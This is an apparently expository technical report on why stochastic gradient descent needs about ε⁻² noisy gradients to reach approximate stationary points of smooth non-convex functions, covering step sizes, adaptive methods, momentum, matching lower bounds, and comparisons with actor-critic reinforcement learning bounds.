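# Sample complexity of stochastic gradient methods on non-convex objectives: the ε⁻² rate and its comparison with actor-critic bounds

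## The problem, the noisy gradient and three meanings of epsilon

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is an iterative method for minimising a function when every available gradient contains random error. It goes back to work by Robbins and Monro in 1951, and variants of it now train most machine-learning models. The method starts at a point x₁ and repeats one update,

x_{k+1} = x_k − η_k g_k,

where g_k is a noisy estimate of the gradient at x_k (the vector of partial derivatives, which points in the direction of steepest increase) and η_k is a step size that the user chooses. The sample complexity of the method is the number of noisy gradients it consumes before it reaches a stated accuracy ε. For smooth functions that need not be convex, and so may have many separate valleys, that number grows like ε⁻² as ε shrinks.

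The same ε⁻² rate has become a benchmark in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Actor-critic methods, a family of reinforcement learning algorithms, are similar enough to SGD that one can ask whether they match its rate.

### Why the target is a stationary point

In general, no algorithm can guarantee finding the function's lowest point with a reasonable amount of computation, even with exact gradients. *A Distributional View of High Dimensional Optimization* (Benning, 2025) gives a short argument why. Take a function that is zero everywhere except for a single dent. If the gradient may change by at most L times the distance moved, a dent of depth h needs a radius of only 2√(h/L). Every query outside the dent returns a value of zero and a gradient of zero, so the algorithm has no clue where to look next. It has to search the whole domain,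 and the number of places where the dent could be in d dimensions grows like (L/h)^(d/2). In a unit cube with L = 1 and h = 0.0025, the dent has radius 0.1 and five of them fit along each edge. In a hundred dimensions, that makes 5¹⁰⁰ places to check, or about 8 × 10⁶⁹.

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Sampling Can Be Faster Than Optimization*, proved that a lower bound of the same form holds even for randomised algorithms with access to derivatives up to any fixed order. Their proof doesn't rely on an unproved conjecture such as P ≠ NP.

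The dented function is, however, trivial for a more modest goal. Its gradient is exactly zero at almost any point one might query, so the first guess is already a stationary point, meaning a point where the gradient vanishes. Approximately stationary points are cheap on less contrived functions too. Hollender and Zampetakis (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Finding Stationary Points in Non-Convex Optimization*, recall the standard reason: wherever the gradient is longer than δ, an exact gradient step of size 1/L lowers the function by an amount of order δ²/L, and a function with a lower bound cannot keep falling. Carmon, Duchi and colleagues (2017), in *Lower Bounds for Finding Stationary Points I*, state the resulting count as at most 2LΔ/δ² steps, where Δ is the height of the starting point above the function's infimum. The dimension has dropped out. (In two dimensions one can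 do better still: Hollender and Zampetakis need only about 1/δ queries.)

A stationary point can be a saddle or a poor local minimum, so finding one does not guarantee a good solution in general. Carmon and colleagues accept this but still defend stationarity as a goal. In some problems, such as recovering a matrix from a few of its entries, the relevant stationary points are all provably close to globally optimal. Local search also does well in practice on problems without such a proof, including neural networks. Stationarity is sufficient for global optimality under gradient domination, an inequality that bounds the gap to the optimum by the gradient norm or its square. Benning considers this condition unrealistic for machine learning in general because it rules out saddle points, though some reinforcement-learning problems satisfy a version of it.

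### What counts as one sample

The usual formal model has a stochastic first-order oracle, a black box that takes a point x, draws a random seed ξ and returns a vector g(x, ξ). The algorithm never sees the true gradient. Ghadimi and Lan (2013), in *Stochastic First- and Zeroth-Order Methods for Nonconvex Stochastic Programming*, analysed SGD in this model under conditions that have since become standard:

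- The function f is L-smooth: ‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all x and y.
- The initial gap Δ = f(x₁) − inf f is finite.
- The oracle is unbiased, so its answers are correct on average: E[g(x, ξ)] = ∇f(x).
- The oracle has bounded variance: E‖g(x, ξ) − ∇f(x)‖² ≤ σ².

One sample is one call to the oracle. In machine learning, f is typically the average loss over a dataset, and a call computes the gradient of the loss on one example drawn at random. Averaging n independent calls at the same point cuts the variance to σ²/n but uses n samples, so a large batch does not by itself make the method more sample-efficient. The dimension does not appear in the conditions, but σ² adds up the errors in all coordinates, so it usually grows with the dimension.

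Ghadimi and Lan don't require successive errors to be independent, only that each error averages zero given everything that happened before it. In reinforcement learning, data from one continuing trajectory can violate even this weaker condition, because the agent's current state depends on the states it just visited.

Ghadimi and Lan's method returns an iterate chosen at random, uniformly if the step size is constant. It cannot pick the iterate with the smallest gradient, because it has no exact gradients to compare. Because the choice is random, their guarantee applies to the average squared gradient norm over the whole run, and the last iterate may be worse.

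### Three accuracies, one letter

Authors use the letter ε for at least three different quantities. Three separate symbols keep them apart here:

- ε is the accuracy in squared gradient norm: E‖∇f(x)‖² ≤ ε. A point that satisfies this is an ε-stationary point.
- δ is the accuracy in gradient norm: E‖∇f(x)‖ ≤ δ.
- ε_opt is the optimality gap: E[f(x)] − inf f ≤ ε_opt.

Ghadimi and Lan measure the squared gradient norm and show that SGD needs O(ε⁻²) oracle calls, where O(·) means "at most a constant times". Arjevani, Carmon and colleagues (2019), in *Lower Bounds for Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization*, measure the norm itself, which they call ε and this report calls δ. They credit Ghadimi and Lan with the bound, which they write as O(ΔLσ²δ⁻⁴) calls. The two bounds are the same theorem, since substituting δ = √ε turns δ⁻⁴ into ε⁻². For example, a squared norm of 0.0001 is a norm of 0.01, and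 both forms give a factor of 10⁸. The same substitution turns the fuller expression in Arjevani and colleagues, ΔLδ⁻²(1 + σ²δ⁻²), into ΔL/ε + ΔLσ²/ε². The term ΔL/ε is the number of calls needed with exact gradients, up to a constant, and the noise term exceeds it once δ falls below σ.

Jensen's inequality justifies the substitution because the square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, so E‖∇f‖² ≤ ε implies E‖∇f‖ ≤ √ε. The converse is false. If the gradient norm is 1 with probability 0.01 and zero otherwise, its mean and its mean square are both 0.01, so the mean square is a hundred times larger than the square of the mean, 0.0001. An upper bound proved for the squared norm, such as Ghadimi and Lan's, therefore carries over to the norm, while a lower bound proved for the norm, such as the one by Arjevani and colleagues, carries over to the squared norm.

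No such substitution converts a bound on the gradient into a bound on the optimality gap, as the dented function shows. That conversion requires gradient domination, and the exponent of ε in the sample complexity then depends on which version of gradient domination holds.

| Result | Squared norm ε | Norm δ | Gap, if gap ≤ c‖∇f‖ | Gap, if gap ≤ c‖∇f‖² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, exact gradients | ε⁻¹ | δ⁻² | ε_opt⁻² | ε_opt⁻¹ |
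| SGD | ε⁻² | δ⁻⁴ | ε_opt⁻⁴ | ε_opt⁻² |
| Variance-reduced methods, under a stronger assumption on the oracle | ε^(−3/2) | δ⁻³ | ε_opt⁻³ | ε_opt^(−3/2) |
| Any method with exponent a | ε^(−a) | δ^(−2a) | ε_opt^(−2a) | ε_opt^(−a) |

The bounds in the two gap columns come from substitution alone, and a proof that uses gradient domination at every step can give much better ones. For instance, Benning shows that with exact gradients and the squared version of the inequality, the gap shrinks by a constant factor per step, so the number of steps grows only like log(1/ε_opt).

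Reinforcement-learning papers mix these conventions. *Sample Complexity of Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient* (Paczolay, Papini and colleagues, 2026) gives a sample complexity of O(ε⁻⁴) for REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient algorithm, which estimates its gradient from complete episodes of experience. It cites a 2022 analysis by Yuan and colleagues. *Policy Mirror Descent with Temporal Difference Learning* (2025) cites the same analysis for Õ(ε⁻²), where the tilde means that logarithmic factors are left out. The two figures differ only in whether ε bounds the gradient norm or its square. *Momentum-Based Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) attributes the ε⁻⁴ rate for REINFORCE to Ghadimi and Lan's theorem, not to the paper that introduced the algorithm.

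Optimality gaps add to the confusion. A table in *Achieving ε⁻² Sample Complexity for Single-Loop Actor-Critic under Minimal Assumptions* (Hamza and Chen, 2026) lists an ε⁻² for reaching a stationary point and, below it in the same column, an ε⁻³ for reaching a near-optimal policy. Only the tick marks in a neighbouring column show that the goals differ, so a careless reader could mistake the ε⁻³ for a worse result. *Optimal Sample Complexity for Single Time-Scale Actor-Critic with Momentum* (Kumar, Dahan and colleagues, 2026) converts between the two explicitly. In its setting the optimality gap is at most a constant times the gradient norm, so ε⁻² in squared gradient norm corresponds to ε_opt⁻⁴ in optimality gap, and ε_opt⁻³ is an improvement.

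### Decision processes, actors and critics

Reinforcement learning usually takes place in a Markov decision process. The agent is in a state s, chooses an action a, collects a reward R(s, a), and moves to a random next state s′ with probability P(s′|s, a). One such move is a transition. A policy π_θ(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state, and the parameters θ might be the weights of a neural network. The return of the policy is

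J(θ) = E[R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …],

where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The aim is to maximise J, so −J plays the part of f. It is generally non-convex.

The value v^π(s) of a policy π is the expected discounted reward from state s onwards. The Q-value Q^π(s, a) is the same expectation when the agent takes action a first and follows π afterwards. The advantage A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − v^π(s) measures how much better a is than the policy's average choice in s.

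The constants from the oracle model reappear here. They can be very large, and the exponent of ε does not reflect them. For policies that store one parameter per state and action and turn these into probabilities with the softmax function, Kumar and colleagues quote a smoothness constant of L = 8/(1 − γ)³ when rewards lie between −1 and 1. At γ = 0.99, L is eight million and the return lies between −100 and 100, so Δ can reach 200.

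"Sample" also needs a new definition, since an environment supplies transitions, not gradients. Paczolay and colleagues describe a method that ends the episode with probability 1 − γ after each transition and adds up the rewards without discounting. The expected total is exactly J(θ), and an episode lasts 1/(1 − γ) transitions on average, or 100 at γ = 0.99. Each episode yields one unbiased gradient estimate, so counting transitions instead of episodes multiplies the expected sample count by 1/(1 − γ) and leaves the exponent of ε unchanged. *A Small-Gain Analysis of Single Timescale Actor Critic* (Olshevsky and Gharesifard, 2022) needs a different correction because it assumes that the critic can draw states directly from the policy's long-run distribution. Converting its sample count to transitions means multiplying by 1/(1 − γ) plus the mixing time, which is roughly the number of steps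 until the current state no longer depends on the starting state.

An actor-critic method splits the work in two. The actor adjusts the policy parameters. By the policy gradient theorem it could follow the gradient of J by averaging Q^π(s, a)∇log π_θ(a|s) over suitably drawn states and actions, but it does not know Q^π. The critic supplies an estimate Q̂, often a weighted sum of known features, Q̂(s, a) = φ(s, a)ᵀω. For sampled states and actions, the two updates are

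θ ← θ + βQ̂(s, a)∇log π_θ(a|s),

ω ← ω + α[R(s, a) + γQ̂(s′, a′) − Q̂(s, a)]φ(s, a),

with step sizes β for the actor and α for the critic. The critic's rule is temporal-difference (TD) learning: it moves the estimate for the current state and action towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate one transition later.

The actor follows a sampled gradient that uses Q̂ in place of Q^π, so an actor-critic method is effectively SGD on −J with a bias that depends on the critic's current error. Olshevsky and Gharesifard observe that with a perfect critic the bias would vanish and the ordinary SGD argument would directly give the ε⁻² rate. That rate is therefore the natural benchmark for a method whose critic is still learning.

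## Why stochastic gradient descent needs about ε⁻² samples

The ε⁻² rate comes from applying one inequality at each step and summing over the run. Ghadimi and Lan prove it for general step sizes. The argument is short enough to give in full for a constant step size η ≤ 1/L.

### The proof

An L-smooth function cannot curve upwards faster than a parabola. For any two points x and y,

f(y) ≤ f(x) + ⟨∇f(x), y − x⟩ + (L/2)‖y − x‖²,

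where ⟨·,·⟩ is the inner product. The first two terms on the right are the tangent to f at x, and the last one limits how far f can rise above that tangent.

Now let y be the next SGD iterate, x_{k+1} = x_k − ηg_k:

f(x_{k+1}) ≤ f(x_k) − η⟨∇f(x_k), g_k⟩ + (Lη²/2)‖g_k‖².

Split the noisy gradient into the true gradient and an error, g_k = ∇f(x_k) + e_k, and collect terms:

f(x_{k+1}) ≤ f(x_k) − (η − Lη²/2)‖∇f(x_k)‖² − (η − Lη²)⟨∇f(x_k), e_k⟩ + (Lη²/2)‖e_k‖².

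The next step is to take expectations. Given everything that happened before step k, the point x_k is fixed and the error e_k averages zero, so the cross term ⟨∇f(x_k), e_k⟩ vanishes. (This is the only place where the proof needs an unbiased oracle. If the gradient estimate has a bias, as an actor's does when its critic is wrong, something is left over here.) The expected value of ‖e_k‖² is at most σ², and η ≤ 1/L makes η − Lη²/2 at least η/2. Therefore

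E f(x_{k+1}) ≤ E f(x_k) − (η/2)E‖∇f(x_k)‖² + Lη²σ²/2.

Add this up over N steps. The intermediate function values cancel, and f can fall by at most Δ in total. Multiplying by 2/(ηN) gives

(1/N) Σ E‖∇f(x_k)‖² ≤ 2Δ/(ηN) + Lησ².

The left side is the average squared gradient norm over the run. On the right, 2Δ/(ηN) is the progress term, which shrinks as ηN grows, and Lησ² is the noise term, which does not depend on N.

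### Choosing the step size

A larger η shrinks the progress term and enlarges the noise term. Their sum is smallest where they are equal, at η = √(2Δ/(LNσ²)), and its value there is 2√(2ΔLσ²/N). Setting this equal to ε and solving for N gives

N = 8ΔLσ²/ε², with η = ε/(2Lσ²).

The condition η ≤ 1/L holds as long as ε ≤ 2σ².

Take Δ = L = σ² = 1 and ε = 0.01. The best step size η is then 0.005, and N is 80,000. With exact gradients the noise term disappears, η can be as large as 1, and 200 steps are enough. Halving ε to 0.005 doubles the count to 400 with exact gradients but quadruples it to 320,000 with noisy ones.

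The second factor of 1/ε arises because noise forces a smaller step size. Suppose the expected squared gradient is above ε. A step then lowers f by at least ηε/2 in expectation, while noise raises it by at most Lη²σ²/2. With exact gradients, η = 1/L lowers f by at least ε/(2L) per step. With noise, the increase would outweigh the decrease at that step size, so η has to shrink in proportion to ε. At η = ε/(2Lσ²), the net decrease is at least ε²/(8Lσ²) per step. Since f can fall by only Δ, there can be at most 8ΔLσ²/ε² such steps, which is the same N as before.

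If η is fixed, running longer eventually stops helping because the noise term doesn't shrink. This limit comes from the method itself, not just the proof. On the parabola f(x) = Lx²/2 with independent errors of variance σ², the iterates keep fluctuating around the minimum, and their mean squared gradient settles at Lησ²/(2 − Lη). For small η, that is about half the noise term.

Olshevsky and Gharesifard describe the same trade-off in terms of rates. If η is proportional to N^(−u), the noise term decays like N^(−u) and the progress term like N^(−(1−u)). The slower of the two determines the bound, so u = 1/2 is the best choice. (Their informal explanation swaps the two labels, but the conclusion is the same.) With u = 3/5, for example, the bound decays like N^(−2/5) and the sample complexity rises from ε⁻² to ε^(−2.5). They point out that an actor-critic method's sample complexity rises in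 this way whenever it slows the actor down to let the critic catch up.

The step size need not be constant. Ghadimi and Lan obtain the same order with steps that grow like √k or shrink like k^(−1/4) over a run of known length. When the length is not known in advance, steps proportional to 1/√k also work, but they add a logarithmic factor to the bound.

### Which iterate to return

The proof bounds only an average over the run, so Ghadimi and Lan's randomized stochastic gradient method returns a random iterate. With varying step sizes, it draws iterate k with probability proportional to 2η_k − Lη_k², the iterate's weight in the summed inequality. The method can also draw the iterate before the run starts and stop at the chosen step, which saves about half the computation.

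The alternatives are worse. Averaging the iterates, as one does for convex functions, can fail here because the average of two points in different valleys may lie on a steep slope between them. Checking every iterate takes many more samples. Estimating one gradient with mean squared error ε takes σ²/ε samples, or 100 in the example, so checking all 80,000 iterates would take 8 million, and the total would grow like ε⁻³.

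A bound on the expected squared gradient norm still allows some bad runs. Suppose a user wants ‖∇f(x)‖² ≤ ε with probability at least 1 − Λ. A direct way to guarantee this is to use Markov's inequality, under which a non-negative quantity exceeds 1/Λ times its mean with probability at most Λ. The expected squared gradient norm must then be at most Λε, which takes about σ²/(Λ²ε²) samples. For Λ = 0.01, that is ten thousand times as many as are needed to bring the expectation down to ε.

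Ghadimi and Lan's two-phase variant avoids most of this increase in samples. The first phase makes S independent runs, each of which returns one random iterate as a candidate. By Markov's inequality, each candidate's squared gradient is at most twice the bound with probability at least 1/2. The probability that all the candidates exceed this level is therefore at most 2^(−S), and S = log₂(2/Λ) runs are enough. The second phase estimates the gradient at each candidate from fresh samples and keeps the candidate with the smallest estimate. The leading term of the sample complexity becomes σ²log(1/Λ)/ε². The second phase adds a term of order σ²log²(1/Λ)/(Λε), which also loses its 1/Λ factor if large errors are exponentially rare.

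The gain appears only when Λ is small, because the constants in their theorem are large. In the running example with Λ = 0.01, the theorem requires 8 runs of about 82 million steps and 2.2 million checking samples per candidate, or 670 million samples in total. One long run with Markov's inequality needs 800 million, which is not much more. At Λ = 0.001, several runs need 1.2 billion samples in total, while one long run needs 80 billion.

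*How Free is Parameter-Free Stochastic Optimization?* (Attia and Koren, 2024) gives a bound for noise that never exceeds a fixed size. The bound holds for a single run with probability 1 − Λ, and log(1/Λ) multiplies only a term of order σ²/N, which is small next to the others. The average over such a run is therefore reliable, and the remaining risk comes from choosing one iterate at random.

### What mini-batches change

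SGD usually averages the gradients of b examples before each step, which cuts the variance to σ²/b. By the formulas above, the best step size is then b times as large and SGD needs 1/b as many steps, so the total number of samples stays the same.

This works until the step size reaches its ceiling of 1/L, at b = 2σ²/ε. Beyond that, a larger batch reduces noise that no longer matters much, and the number of steps cannot drop below the noiseless count. In the running example:

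| Batch size | Step size | Steps | Noisy gradients in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 4,000 | 80,000 |
| 200 | 1 | 400 | 80,000 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 211 | 422,000 |

A machine that computes 200 gradients in parallel could thus finish in 400 rounds instead of 80,000, which saves time but uses the same number of samples.

### When L, σ and Δ are unknown

The best step size depends on constants that a user rarely knows. Ghadimi and Lan's bound implies that if η is too large or too small by a factor c, but still at most 1/L, the part of the bound that decays like 1/√N grows by a factor (c + 1/c)/2. A tenfold error in the step size therefore makes this term about five times as large, and offsetting that takes about 25 times as many samples. Ghadimi and Lan also note that one can overestimate L by a factor of up to √N and keep the 1/√N rate.

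Steps much longer than 1/L can make the iterates diverge. On f(x) = Lx²/2 with exact gradients, each step multiplies x by 1 − ηL, which is below −1 if η exceeds 2/L. A decaying step size eventually becomes short enough, but the iterates can be very far from the minimum by then. *Two Sides of One Coin* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2023) shows that SGD with steps η/√k still converges for any initial η, and that the number of samples still grows as ε⁻² up to logarithms (δ⁻⁴ in the paper's gradient-norm convention). However, the constant contains a factor (4e)^(2η²L²). During about the first η²L² steps, the step size exceeds 1/L and the function value can keep growing.

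They also proved that this scheme cannot avoid an exponential factor, even with exact gradients. In their one-variable example, the iterates start in a steep valley, overshoot further at every step, and land at the top of a long, nearly flat slope, when the steps have become too short to descend it quickly. The lower bound contains a factor (8e)^(η²L²/8), which is about 5 × 10¹⁶ for an initial step ten times 1/L. A constant that large makes the ε⁻² rate useless in practice. *Stochastic Adaptive Gradient Descent Without Descent* (2025) likewise finds that a standard bound on the optimality gap of SGD can grow exponentially with the initial step size, and proposes a step-size rule whose constants do not depend on that choice.

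**AdaGrad-type step sizes.** Another remedy is to compute the step size from the gradients seen so far. AdaGrad-Norm, the simplest such method, uses

η_k = a/√(‖g₁‖² + … + ‖g_k‖²),

usually with a small constant added to the denominator. If the steps are too long and the gradients blow up, the sum blows up too and the next steps are short. When noise dominates, the sum is about kσ² and the step size is about a/(σ√k), which has the right order even though nobody supplied σ. Without noise the sum levels off and the step size stops shrinking, as it should.

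The proof above does not carry over directly, because η_k now depends on the error in g_k and the cross term no longer averages to zero. Liu (2026), in *Can Adaptive Gradient Methods Converge under Heavy-Tailed Noise?*, gives a short way round this for functions that are bounded above as well as below. The paper is mainly about noise with infinite variance, but the argument also covers the ordinary case. It divides the one-step inequality by η_k before taking expectations:

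⟨∇f(x_k), g_k⟩ ≤ (f(x_k) − f(x_{k+1}))/η_k + (L/2)η_k‖g_k‖².

The left side again has expectation E‖∇f(x_k)‖². Let V be the sum of the squared noisy gradients and H the distance between the supremum and the infimum of f. Summed over the run, the first term on the right is at most H√V/a and the second is at most aL√V. Let U be the expected sum of the squared true gradients. The expected value of √V is at most about σ√N + √U, so U is at most a constant times (H/a + aL)(σ√N + √U). Solving for U and dividing by N gives an average squared gradient of order (H/a + aL)σ/√N, plus a term of order 1/N. This matches SGD's rate without requiring knowledge of σ, and a poor choice of a worsens the bound by a polynomial factor instead of an exponential one.

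Boundedness from above is a restrictive assumption, since even a parabola violates it. *Fast Stochastic Second-Order Adagrad for Nonconvex Bound-Constrained Optimization* (2025) notes that other analyses, including one by Ward, Wu and Bottou, assumed bounded gradients instead. Yang and colleagues object that this assumption hides the problem that adaptive steps solve, because the bound on the gradients can itself be exponentially large. They show that AdaGrad-Norm achieves the ε⁻² rate up to logarithmic factors under the standard conditions alone, again with only polynomial dependence on a and L. In their experiments on a parabola and a small neural network for handwritten digits, SGD with too large an initial step ran into huge gradients, but AdaGrad did not.

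Adaptivity does have a price. Liu proves a lower bound for AdaGrad on functions of one variable, where it coincides with AdaGrad-Norm. Converted to squared gradient norm, the number of steps is at least of order

(Δ²/a² + a²L²ln²(aL/√ε)) · (1/ε + σ²/ε²).

The first factor is at least (ΔL/2)ln(2ΔL/ε) for every choice of a, so AdaGrad's sample complexity must include a logarithm that tuned SGD's does not. Liu's upper bound is consistent with this even though it has no logarithm, because it depends on H, which can be far larger than Δ.

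Some adaptive rules can also fail or converge very slowly. Normalised SGD divides each noisy gradient by its own length. Suppose the true gradient is 0.1 and the oracle returns −0.1 with probability 0.9 and 1.9 with probability 0.1. The oracle is unbiased, but on average nine out of ten normalised steps go the wrong way. Yang and colleagues prove that for any bounded sequence of step lengths, there are problems on which the gradient norm never falls below a certain level. Averaging the gradients before normalising them fixes this and restores the ε⁻² rate. AMSGrad, a modification of the Adam optimiser, can converge at an arbitrarily slow polynomial rate in the version they study.

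None of these methods improves on the exponent of ε that well-tuned SGD achieves, but practitioners often find that adaptive methods train faster. Jiang, Maladkar and Mokhtari (2024) offer one explanation in *Convergence Analysis of Adaptive Gradient Methods under Refined Smoothness and Noise Assumptions*. The full AdaGrad method keeps a separate step size for each coordinate, while SGD has a single step size limited by the steepest coordinate. They gave each coordinate its own smoothness constant and noise level, and measured the gradient by the sum of its absolute entries instead of its Euclidean norm. When only a few coordinates are steep and noisy, and they are the same ones, AdaGrad can beat SGD by a factor of up to the dimension d. The change of norm is necessary for this result. They show that with exact gradients and the Euclidean norm, even under the refined assumptions, no deterministic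 method can beat gradient descent by more than a factor of two in the worst case, because the hardest function varies along only one coordinate.

Attia and Koren show that a much simpler method, a search over step sizes, works at least as well in theory. It runs SGD with each step size on a grid that doubles from a lower limit to an upper limit, draws a few random iterates from every run, and chooses among them as in the second phase of Ghadimi and Lan's method. One of these step sizes is within a factor of two of the best, so by the formula above it loses at most 25% in accuracy. If the limits differ by a factor of a million, the grid has about 20 points. Up to logarithmic factors, the result matches tuned SGD, whereas the known bounds for AdaGrad-type steps are worse by a polynomial factor unless the user knows Δ/L quite precisely.

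Khaled and Jin (2024), in *Tuning-Free Stochastic Optimization*, independently reached a similar result. Their method matches the best known high-probability bound for tuned SGD, which contains an extra term of order σ²/N. They also prove that no method given only rough ranges for L, Δ and σ can match, with high probability and up to logarithmic factors, the in-expectation bound, which lacks this term. The difficulty arises when ΔL is far smaller than σ²/N. The starting point is then already excellent and tuned SGD barely moves, but a method given only rough ranges cannot detect this, since N samples determine a gradient only to within a mean squared error of σ²/N. The extra term accounts for only about σ²/ε samples, so the rate remains ε⁻². Both papers assume bounded or very light-tailed noise, a stronger assumption than the finite variance that tuned SGD needs.

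### Why momentum leaves the exponent unchanged

SGD often runs with momentum, which adds a fraction β of the previous move to the current one:

x_{k+1} = x_k − ηg_k + β(x_k − x_{k−1}).

With momentum, each gradient contributes to the current update with weight η, to the next with weight βη, to the one after with weight β²η, and so on. These weights add up to η/(1 − β), so momentum with β = 0.9 behaves much like a step size ten times as large. *Implicit regularization in Heavy-ball momentum accelerated stochastic gradient descent* (2023) confirms this for small steps on a locally quadratic function without noise.

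A change of variables makes the comparison exact. Let m_k = βm_{k−1} + g_k be the accumulated gradient and define

z_k = x_k − (ηβ/(1 − β))m_{k−1}.

Algebra gives z_{k+1} = z_k − (η/(1 − β))g_k. So z_k follows the plain SGD update, except that the oracle evaluates the gradient at the nearby point x_k. The distance between z_k and x_k is proportional to η, so smoothness limits the resulting error in the squared gradient to order η², which is negligible next to the noise term of order η. The rest of the proof is unchanged. *Vanilla SGD with Momentum Survives Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) uses an auxiliary sequence of the same form in its analysis.

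The published bounds agree. *In-Expectation Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Methods under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) sets the step size to (1 − β)c/√N. With finite variance, its bound on the average squared gradient is of order Δ/(c√N) + Lcσ²/√N + σ²/N, and β affects it only through an upper limit on c. *A Simple Convergence Proof of Adam and Adagrad* (2020) extends Ghadimi and Lan's proof to momentum but also assumes bounded gradients. β affects its bound through a factor of order 1/(1 − β).

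Standard momentum does not lower the exponent. Although m_k averages over roughly the last 1/(1 − β) gradients and is less noisy than any one of them, successive steps reuse the same errors, which add up to the same total displacement as without momentum. The older gradients were also computed at points that the method has already left. Recursive momentum, as in the STORM algorithm, corrects for that shift and lowers the exponent, but it needs a stronger assumption on the oracle.

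Nesterov's acceleration, a more elaborate form of momentum, doesn't help on general non-convex functions either. Ghadimi and Lan (2013), in *Accelerated Gradient Methods for Nonconvex Nonlinear and Stochastic Programming*, obtained a bound of L/ε + Lσ²/ε² for a stochastic version, the same order as for SGD. *Convergence Analysis of Stochastic Accelerated Gradient Methods for Generalized Smooth Optimizations* (2025) combines acceleration with AdaGrad-type steps, and its bound on the average squared gradient again decays like 1/N + 1/√N up to logarithms. Acceleration does help when f is convex, where Ghadimi and Lan's method needs only about ε^(−1/3) exact gradients or ε^(−4/3) noisy ones.

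## Why no method can do better on the general problem

Under the standard conditions, no algorithm can lower SGD's exponent, including those that use good step sizes, adaptive rules or momentum. Arjevani and colleagues proved that every algorithm, randomised or not, needs at least cΔLσ²/ε² noisy gradients in the worst case, where c is a positive constant that does not depend on the problem. SGD's upper bound has the same form, so SGD is optimal up to a constant factor.

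### What the theorem covers

The lower bound holds under the same conditions on the function and the oracle as Ghadimi and Lan's upper bound, but the dimension can be as large as the proof requires. The theorem also assumes ε ≤ c′ΔL for some constant c′. This excludes little, because the squared gradient norm at the starting point is at most 2ΔL, so the starting point already meets the target for any larger ε.

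The algorithm may use unlimited computation and randomness, and it may choose each query based on all earlier answers. The oracle also gives it the exact value of f at every point it queries. The algorithm may query several points at once with the same random seed, as variance-reduced methods do, and this counts as only one round. For any such algorithm, there is a function in the class on which E‖∇f(x)‖ is still above √ε after cΔLσ²/ε² rounds.

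The bound also holds if every noisy gradient is the exact gradient of a randomly drawn loss function, as in machine learning. Arjevani and colleagues extend it, for a restricted class of algorithms, to the case where the algorithm chooses the seed, which is like choosing which training example to look at. That construction uses a very large dataset, with about (σ²/ε)^(ΔL/ε) examples, ignoring constants. If there are only n examples, n calls give the exact gradient, and gradient descent finishes after about nΔL/ε calls, which is fewer than ΔLσ²/ε² whenever n is below σ²/ε.

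### A chain of coordinates

The proof starts from a function that Carmon and colleagues built for exact gradients. An algorithm has to discover its coordinates one at a time. With T coordinates, the function is

F(x) = −Ψ(1)Φ(x₁) + Σ [Ψ(−x_{i−1})Φ(−x_i) − Ψ(x_{i−1})Φ(x_i)],

where the sum runs from i = 2 to T. Φ is a smooth step that rises from 0 to about 4. Ψ acts as a switch: it is exactly zero up to 1/2 and then rises smoothly.

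At the origin, only the first term has a nonzero slope, so the gradient points along x₁ alone. Increasing x₁ lowers F. Once x₁ passes 1/2, Ψ(x₁) becomes positive, and increasing x₂ lowers F too. Moving x₂ past 1/2 then makes F depend on x₃, and so on down the chain. The terms with minus signs have the same effect for negative values, so a method can't skip a coordinate by going in the negative direction. Because Ψ is flat below 1/2, all higher derivatives at the origin that involve x₂ or a later coordinate are also zero.

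The gradient norm stays above 1 until the last coordinate exceeds 1 in absolute value, so an algorithm must move through the whole chain to find a stationary point. F starts at most 12T above its infimum, an average of at most 12 per coordinate.

Rescaling then fits the chain to any L, Δ and ε. The slope along the chain should be about √ε. With curvature at most L, the slope can rise to that size and return to zero over a distance of about √ε/L, while the function falls by about ε/L. A total drop of Δ therefore allows about ΔL/ε links. If each gradient reveals only one link, an algorithm needs about ΔL/ε gradients, the same as gradient descent up to a constant. Carmon and colleagues proved this bound for the noiseless case, even for randomised algorithms that receive every derivative of f at each query.

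Parallel computing doesn't help with the chain either. *The Adaptive Complexity of Finding a Stationary Point* (2025) shows that, in high dimension, even a method that queries many points per round needs at least the same order of rounds. Up to constants, the floor of about 200 steps for large mini-batches is therefore not specific to SGD.

### Noise that hides the next link

Arjevani and colleagues keep the chain and put all the noise on the next coordinate to discover, which they define as the one after the last coordinate whose absolute value exceeds 1/4 (before rescaling). At each query, with probability p, the oracle returns the derivative in that coordinate divided by p, and otherwise it returns zero there. All other coordinates are exact. The expected value in the noisy coordinate is the true derivative, so the oracle is unbiased.

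A zero gives the algorithm no information about where to go next, so each link takes 1/p queries on average and the whole chain takes about T/p. More precisely, with probability at least 1/2 the algorithm has not finished the chain after (T − 1)/(2p) queries. In that case the rescaled gradient norm is above 2√ε, so its expectation is above √ε.

The variance limit determines how small p can be. If the hidden derivative is g, the variance of the answer is g²(1 − p)/p. After rescaling, no single derivative of the chain exceeds a constant times √ε, so a p of order ε/σ² keeps the variance below σ². The chain has about ΔL/ε links and each takes about σ²/ε tries, so the total is about ΔLσ²/ε².

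With Δ = L = σ² = 1 and ε = 0.01 again, and ignoring constants, the chain has 100 links and the slope along the next one is 0.1. In that coordinate the oracle returns 10 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise, so its output has mean 0.1 and variance 0.99. Each link takes 100 queries on average to discover, so all 100 links take 10,000, compared with 100 queries without noise. Estimating one gradient with mean squared error ε also takes σ²/ε = 100 queries, so the lower bound is the number of queries the noiseless problem needs multiplied by the number needed for a single gradient estimate.

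Putting the noise on one coordinate is essential. If the oracle instead randomized the whole gradient, returning ∇F/p with probability p and zero otherwise, the lower bound would be only σ²/ε. Many coordinates of the chain can have a slope at once, so the squared length of the gradient can be of order Tε. To keep the variance below σ², p would then have to be T times as large, which would cancel the factor of T from the chain's length.

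The choice of coordinate also makes the oracle's noisy gradients jump when x crosses the threshold. Requiring these gradients to be mean-squared smooth rules out such jumps and reduces the lower bound to ε^(−3/2).

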